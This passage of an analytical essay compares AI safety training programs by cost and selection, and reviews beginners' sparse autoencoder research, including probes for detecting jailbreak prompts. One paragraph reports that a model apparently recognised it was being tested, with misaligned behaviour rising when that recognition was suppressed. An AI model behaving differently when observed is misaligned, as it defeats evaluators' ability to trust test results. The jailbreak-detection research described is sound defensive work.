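The camp is also cheap because its organisers have often worked for little. AI Safety Camp says they ran the 2024 edition "without funds". In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen asked for up to $126,000 for salaries, tools and computing. With 135 participants, that would be about $930 each.

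SPAR's costs are the hardest to isolate. Open Philanthropy's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* lists an early grant of $189,350, but Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* lists it as $13,300 after a revision in September 2025. A cost per mentee based on the first figure would be about 14 times too high. Later money went to Kairos as a whole. It received $195,000 in general support, according to Good Ventures, and $886,285 for its work with student groups, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project*. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, which will also pay for workshops, a residency and an incubator for new organisations.

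Salaries for SPAR's spring round probably came to no more than about $860 for each of its 340 or so mentees. This estimate assumes that all three people Kairos employed in January 2026 worked only on SPAR for half a year and earned $195,000 annually, the most it now advertises for senior jobs outside the most expensive cities. Computing and any other expenses would be extra. Kairos no longer wants to keep such expenses low, and it plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, so the cost per mentee will probably rise.

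Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2024) gives a single total for the sixth and seventh MATS programs. The seventh had 77 fellows, and the table is based on the assumption that the sixth was the same size. Good Ventures lists the $660,000 in research expenses separately, which brings the seventh program to about $30,500 per fellow. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2025) adds $2,321,550 for fellows in that cohort who continued their projects. Dividing this by 77 would be wrong because not everyone continued. LASR Labs' cost per fellow was at least the stipend, which was £11,000 in summer 2026.

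### Who bears the cost

By these figures, a MATS fellow costs funders about 40 times as much as a camp participant. Much of that gap arises because MATS pays its fellows, while most people at the camp work at least 130 hours for nothing or for a small stipend. At $40 an hour, the rate of MATS's 2027 stipend, those hours are worth $5,200. Adding that to the $760 funders spend per participant brings the camp's cost to about $6,000 per person, so a MATS fellow costs about five times as much.

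The same adjustment raises the cost of a sprint from $120 to about $800 and of ARENA from $9,400 to about $17,400. The camp and the sprints can still be good value, since people join by choice and many have to keep up a job or a degree. But a funder who looks only at grants will underestimate what participants give up to attend the part-time formats, and people with little money or free time are the most likely to stay away.

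Arb Research also estimated the camp's cost per new safety researcher. It took the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, assumed 100 participants, and applied its estimate that 5% to 10% of them become researchers because of the camp. These figures give a range from $6,000 (the small budget and the high rate) to $60,000 (the large budget and the low rate). Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out both extremes.

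Those budgets were for future editions, but the 5% to 10% comes mainly from three earlier ones, so the estimate holds only if the camp is as effective at its new size as it was when smaller. For comparison, Arb found that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, paid about $53,000 for a year of training in AI safety. Arb also cautioned that programs for different career stages complement one another, so the camp's low cost per researcher is no reason to stop funding programs for later stages.

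### People who appear in several counts

Many participants move from one program to another. ARENA's alumni include MATS and LASR fellows, and SPAR advises technical applicants to work through ARENA's curriculum first. The prizes at an Apart sprint on AI governance in January 2026 included a faster route into Apart's own fellowship and into one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Eight participants in ARENA 8.0 had a background in AI safety, and ARENA says some of them had just finished another program. Liza Tennant took ARENA 5.0 and returned for 8.0 as a guest speaker from Google DeepMind.

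Georg Lange continued to work on SAEs when he moved from the MATS-supported work on supervised dictionaries to mentoring at SPAR. Money spent at MATS therefore also helped pay for some of what SPAR's mentees learned about SAEs.

Chris Leong's path is outside SAE research, but he has described it in more detail. He joined AI Safety Camp in 2020 and returned years later to lead a project on AI systems that give wise advice. ERA, another fellowship, then selected him to work on technical governance. He wrote in a comment on the camp's funding request that leading the project had sharpened his research direction and that the weekly meetings had made him finish work he would have put off. He thought leading the project might also have helped him get the fellowship, but said there was no way to know how much. He is counted twice in the camp's totals and once in ERA's.

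Papers are just as hard to credit to a single program. Suppose someone attends ARENA, joins a camp team, and then publishes a paper on SAEs as a MATS fellow. By the estimates above, funders have spent about $40,700 on her training. MATS would count only its own $30,500 as the cost of the paper, and the two earlier programs could each claim her as a success. If she had gone straight to MATS, she might have spent her first weeks learning to handle activations and run out of time for the result that made the paper worth publishing.

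Counting the SAE researchers who first learned about the method in a short course would require tracking people rather than programs. Kairos is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, in which organisations record participants and job applicants with their consent. Its main purpose is recruitment, but Kairos also hopes to use it to track what programs achieve. If it also recorded research methods, it could provide this count.

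### Selection

Most of Apart's sprints are open to anyone, whereas ARENA 8.0 made offers to 6% of its applicants. AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for its 10th edition. If each of the 27 teams took four people besides the lead, it accepted about 27%. SPAR's current round drew 6,000 applications. If each came from a different person and there are 500 places, the acceptance rate would be about 8%. Longterm Wiki lists a rate of about 15% for MATS, but this figure is machine-compiled and the stipend listed next to it is out of date.

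An admission rate depends on who applies as well as on how good an applicant has to be, so these rates don't necessarily mean that a course for learners is harder to enter than a research fellowship. People who doubt that they could do research full time may never apply to MATS. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos reports that many of the additional applications were weaker and that the number of strong ones grew more slowly. SPAR's admission rate would have fallen sharply even if its mentors had kept the same standard.

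Selection can also produce a high success rate without any teaching. Suppose 600 people want to learn about SAEs, and 60 of them would publish on SAEs within two years whatever happened. A course uses tests to admit 30 of the 600, including 15 who would publish anyway. Even if the course teaches nothing, half of its alumni publish. If all 600 join an open sprint that also teaches nothing, one in ten publishes, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the course's admission tests.

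The real programs presumably teach something, but the same effect skews any comparison of their alumni. It particularly disadvantages the camp and the sprints, because they accept people whom other programs would reject. Tristan Williams, who led a camp project, thought he had too little experience to lead one at SPAR and was grateful that the camp had judged his idea more than his record.

SPAR could measure the effect of its teaching by choosing some participants at random. Its mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and SPAR tells applicants that the difference between those who get in and those who don't can be small. A mentor with two equally good candidates for the last place could draw lots, and SPAR could check on both a year later. After 100 such draws, it would have two groups of 100 people who differed only by chance at the start. But only 3% to 5% of its listed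 projects name SAEs, so about four of the draws would be for SAE places. SPAR would need many rounds of draws to measure the effect of its SAE projects in particular.

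## How good the beginners' work was

Low costs and high participant numbers mean little if the research is wrong. Six criteria help in judging an SAE result, whether it comes from a weekend or a fellowship:

- The question is specific enough that the answer could be no.
- The researchers ran a baseline, meaning a simpler method on the same task.
- They tested the result on held-out data, which they hadn't used to build it, and ideally on data of a different kind.
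- The result holds for several SAEs, since any one SAE may have quirks.
- Outside reviewers accepted the work for a conference or journal.
- Other researchers later used it.

A weekend team can ask a clear question, run a baseline and hold out some data. Replication, peer review and later use usually take months, so a short project can lack them even if its findings are correct.

### Why baselines became decisive

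Through most of 2024, researchers judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given L0. They could measure this without knowing a model's true features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it made significant tactical errors by working this way and learned far more from practical tasks.

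Detecting a property of a text is one such task, and a linear probe is the obvious baseline. There was good reason to expect SAEs to beat it. A probe trained on thousands of raw activation values can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents is less likely to. The SAE should therefore help most when data are scarce or misleading.

In October 2024, researchers reported an early comparison in the Transformer Circuits Thread. SAE latents did best on synthetic prompts about bioweapons, while raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The comparison covered only one task, so it couldn't show how often SAEs would help.

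### The probing study

Two MATS fellows from MIT, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, led a much broader test under Neel Nanda. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they and their colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page.

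The team ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token. To build an SAE probe, it found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, then trained a logistic regression on them. For comparison, it trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. It repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

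The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The team tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the five baselines. For each dataset, it chose the method with the best validation score and recorded that method's score on separate test data, once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. Adding a method can lower the test score. If the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, a researcher will choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test.

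With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team expected this, so it also tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the team changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
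| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered, for example by translation (8 datasets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 under covariate shift, when the team translated the texts into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It mostly tracked the English words, though its label would have suggested that it tracked the concept.

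The team also looked into why the earlier comparison had favoured SAEs. At the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. When the team instead took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, as the earlier researchers had, the share rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. But the baselines were still using only the last token. The team therefore built a probe that could also read the whole text:

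score = Σ a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = softmax(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t, and q and v are learned. The softmax turns the values of x_t · q into weights that add up to 1. If a text has two tokens with values of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight. When this baseline was included, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

SAEs did better at exposing faults in datasets. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes contradicted a quarter of the labels. Another latent, which fired mainly on punctuation, separated AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. The team later found both faults using logistic regression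 as well.

SAEs may still be useful despite this result. In an online discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this comparison, so the results are little evidence about how useful SAEs are for discovering circuits. The respondent agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features, but said SAEs had seemed useful for more than that. The reader also objected that the team had used one layer for every dataset, which handicaps a probe limited to a few latents. The respondent accepted this in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference.

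### SAEBench

The probing study covers one use of SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) combines eight kinds of test so researchers can compare SAEs on more than reconstruction.

| Test | What a good SAE does |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | Reconstructs activations with few active latents and little damage to the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Has latents that a language model can describe well enough to predict when they fire |
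| Sparse probing | Detects a labelled property with very few latents |
| Feature absorption | Has general latents that don't fall silent when a specific latent fires |
| Unlearning | Lets researchers suppress dangerous knowledge and leave other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | Lets researchers remove a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Has latents whose removal affects one property and spares the rest |
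| RAVEL | Lets researchers change one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, without changing others |

People from the training programs helped build it. David Chanin, from the LASR team that discovered absorption, worked on the absorption test, and ARENA's Callum McDougall worked on automated interpretability.

An SAE can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a team could make its SAE look better than it is by reporting only the best results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs don't consistently outperform older ones on most of SAEBench's practical tasks. The probing team compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that probing performance rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was too small to be statistically significant.

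### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published negative results from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had tried to detect prompts in which a user wants to do harm, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safety training).

The team trained its classifiers on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others. It also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. On the unfamiliar data, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

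The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the SAE was losing information. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when the data was familiar, but 0.048 lower when it was unfamiliar. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs helped in one way, by revealing a flaw in the dataset. A latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before training its final probes, so the SAE also contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

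Smith and colleagues didn't think these results alone justified a change of direction. They also cited failures on other tasks, absorption, and the lack of convincing successes. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, but they kept SAEs as a tool.

By the end of 2025, the team had extended the same reasoning to all its work under the name "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers pick a task on current models that stands in for a longer-term safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and develop complex ones only if those fail. Google DeepMind illustrates this with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it often recognised it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose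 to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

### The case still made for SAEs

Researchers can use an SAE to find things nobody had thought to label, whereas a probe can find only what its labels describe. One example is the latents for known and unknown entities that an Apart team tried to reproduce. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for this kind of discovery, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they are looking for.

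Some critics reject judging interpretability by tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that doing so favours whatever beats the baselines over whatever increases understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, citing Newton and Darwin. These are reasonable defences of basic research, but they don't apply to an SAE proposed as a detector, because a detector has a task that other methods can also do.

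Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) defends models by steering latents in freely available SAEs. The main method compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak, so it needs attacks that leave the original wording intact. However, the paper reports that the defence also beat alternatives on attacks that reworded the request.

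*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reproduced the selection of latents in one model and examined the 25 that were selected. Twenty-one seemed to respond to a token's position, and only four to its context. Steering the 21 gave substantial protection against unfamiliar jailbreaks, while steering the four did little. The SAE therefore helped defend the model, but probably not because the latents detect harmful content.

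Michael Yu's *SAEBER* used SAEs on models that design and fold proteins. Yu trained probes on both raw and SAE activations to detect potentially harmful designs, and the best probe used SAE latents. The dataset had only 275 sequences, so a small difference between the best probes could be luck. The report lists Yu as a MATS fellow and was written with Apart Research, so both programs could count it as their own work.

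### The sprint classifier

The Goodfire sprint entry described in *Apart Hackathon* classified attack prompts by their SAE latents. To show that the SAE helped, the team would need to compare its classifier with a linear probe on raw activations and with a text-only classifier, and to test all three on attack types absent from training. It's unclear whether the team did any of this.

Later work shows how much these tests can change the results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. The linear probe's AUC fell to 0.912, and an SAE probe reached only 0.838.

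The SAE probe used activations from layer 27 and the raw probe used layer 31, but this doesn't explain the gap, because raw activations from the two layers did about equally well. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the SAE probe did better, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for the raw probe. A team that tested only one model could easily have concluded, wrongly, that one kind of probe is better in general.

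Fomin attributes the fall to regularities within each dataset, such as email formatting, which help a classifier on familiar datasets but don't carry over to new ones. Relying on them is easiest when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, because recognising the dataset then gives away the answer. But such datasets don't account for the gap, which averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two. From the SAE latents, Fomin could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. To find latents that worked as shortcuts, he compared each latent's weight w in the full classifier with its weight w₋ᵢ after removing dataset i:

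retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets

A retention near 100% means that the latent remains useful whichever dataset is left out. One latent had a retention of 3%, so a weight of 2 would drop to 0.06 without a particular dataset. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 50%. Removing them barely changed the AUC, since other latents could replace them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap. The sprint team hoped to learn about attacks by interpreting its classifier, but if the classifier used shortcuts like these, the team might have learned about its datasets instead.

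A text-only classifier matters because it needs no access to a model's activations. Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts. Fomin's raw probe caught 69.7% and wrongly flagged 6.8%, though it did much better on jailbreaks. Much of the information in latents may also be available from the text. *Competitive AI Safety is the loss function to make sure AI*, one participant's project in a 30-hour sprint run by the course provider BlueDot, trained a small program to predict a Gemma SAE's latents from text alone. The program's top five predictions were right 95% of the time.

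Leaving out a dataset is also a weaker test than leaving out an attack type, because the remaining datasets may contain similar attacks. The Google DeepMind team came closer to leaving out an attack type by holding out whole jailbreaks, and the linear probe did almost perfectly in that test.

In the 2026 preprint *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman also found that raw probes outperformed SAE probes on all four models he tried. The difference ranged from 0.05 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger difference may be unreliable, because the SAE probe scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing and far below the 0.838 that Fomin found for the same model with a different SAE and different data. Rahman recommends detecting attacks with a raw probe, then using SAE latents to explain the prompts it flags. This approach would suit the sprint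 team's aim of auditing models, provided someone checks the explanations.

### Scoring the projects

The table shows how projects from each research format did on the six criteria. A question mark means the answer is unclear, and "no" under peer review or later use means none is known.

| Project | Format | Clear question | Baseline | Held-out test | Several SAEs | Peer review | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
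| Describing neurons, 2022 | Apart sprint | Yes | Yes | ? | Does not apply | No | ? |
| Attack-prompt classifier | Apart sprint | Yes | ? | ? | No | No | No |
| Medical hallucinations | Apart sprint | Yes | ? | Partly | No | No | No |
| SAE errors | AI Safety Camp | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No | No |
| SAEs with a prior | SPAR | Yes | Weak | ? | Partly | No | By the same team |
| Supervised dictionaries | MATS | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | ? |
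| Feature absorption | LASR Labs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probing study | MATS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The medical team is rated "partly" because it tested its classifiers on new questions but chose its steering strength after seeing the results. The SPAR team compared its design with a standard SAE, but that SAE was poorly tuned and had fewer active latents. The absorption work is rated "yes" for later use mainly because absorption became a test in SAEBench, but Chanin helped build that test, so this later use is less independent than it looks. The table omits projects for which only the aims are known, such as Jake Ward's statistical tests at the camp.

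The neuron project shows that a weekend is long enough to compare a method with a baseline. The baseline was the usual way to describe a neuron, which was to read the texts that activated it most. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* reports that, in two case studies, the project's pruned and varied versions of these texts revealed behaviour that wasn't obvious from the originals.

### What the format explains

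Time explains much of the difference in replication. The probing team trained up to 113,000 classifiers in the scarce-data condition alone, by combining 20 training sizes, 113 datasets, five baseline methods and ten settings for each method. No weekend team could plan, run and check an experiment of that size. The LASR team needed months to go from noticing one odd latent to studying hundreds of SAEs.

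Even a short project has time for a baseline, because a team that already has the activations and labels can train a logistic regression in minutes. The sprint team worked through Goodfire's service, so it might have had to load the Llama model separately to get raw activations, but it could have built a text-only baseline from word counts on any laptop.

A longer project gives a team time to find out that its first baseline was too weak. The probing team repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared when it improved the baseline. Its first public post, a few months before the paper, was substantially more favourable to SAEs. If the project had ended there, two talented fellows with an excellent mentor would have left that conclusion uncorrected. Sprints always end at about that stage, so their reports will tend to contain early successes that nobody has yet tried hard to disprove.

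Supervisors help by raising doubts sooner. Nanda suggested comparing SAEs with a supervised dictionary, which gave that project a strong standard from the start. Conference reviewers add a further check because they can ask for a missing experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues had to satisfy reviewers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, whereas a sprint's judges have only a few minutes or hours for each report and can't send it back for revision.

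### What selection explains

Selection affects the comparison because fellowships choose people who are already likely to do good research. Kantamneni, Engels and Chanin also all had university affiliations, and they might have run proper baselines even at a weekend sprint.

The choice of projects also favours the fellowships. Absorption became well known because it succeeded, while the two SAE entries from the Goodfire sprint are just ones that their authors wrote about online. Comparing a conference oral presentation with an ordinary sprint report exaggerates the difference between the formats. The table omits LASR's weaker projects and the best unpublished sprint reports.

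A fairer comparison would draw SAE projects at random from each program and give them to reviewers who don't know where they came from. The reviewers would record whether each project had a baseline and a held-out test. They could also compare projects by the same person in different programs, such as a sprint report and a later fellowship paper. This would help separate the effect of the format from differences between participants, although the person would have been more experienced the second time.

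Journal standards may also be the wrong ones for a sprint, whose purpose is to teach. The medical team, for example, learned what its tools couldn't do and reported it openly. Exercises in ARENA aren't meant to produce findings.

This is a good reason not to expect peer review, replication or later use from a weekend project. Projects still need a baseline and a held-out test, because these are among the habits a beginner most needs to learn. Apart could teach them with little effort by including a raw-activation probe in its starter code and asking every team to report the probe's score next to its own.

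### Newcomers after the doubts

The Goodfire sprint took place before the probing study and Google DeepMind's announcement, so its participants could hardly have taken either into account. They could have known about the comparison in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which appeared a month before the sprint.

There is no sign in the project lists since then that short formats kept steering newcomers towards SAEs. Only a small share of SPAR projects named SAEs in spring 2025, when the doubts were just appearing, and the share was no larger a year later. Apart's sprints, meanwhile, moved on to other subjects.

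Full-time fellows also moved to other methods. A LASR team trained activation probes for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a year after another LASR team used probes to expose flaws in SAEs.

ARENA kept its SAE exercises even though McDougall had helped produce the negative results. Since 2026, its learners have studied linear probes first. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, which gave newcomers better SAEs to work with than they had before the doubts about SAEs arose. Someone who starts with SAEs today can still learn a good deal about a model's activations, and has less reason to leave out linear probes.
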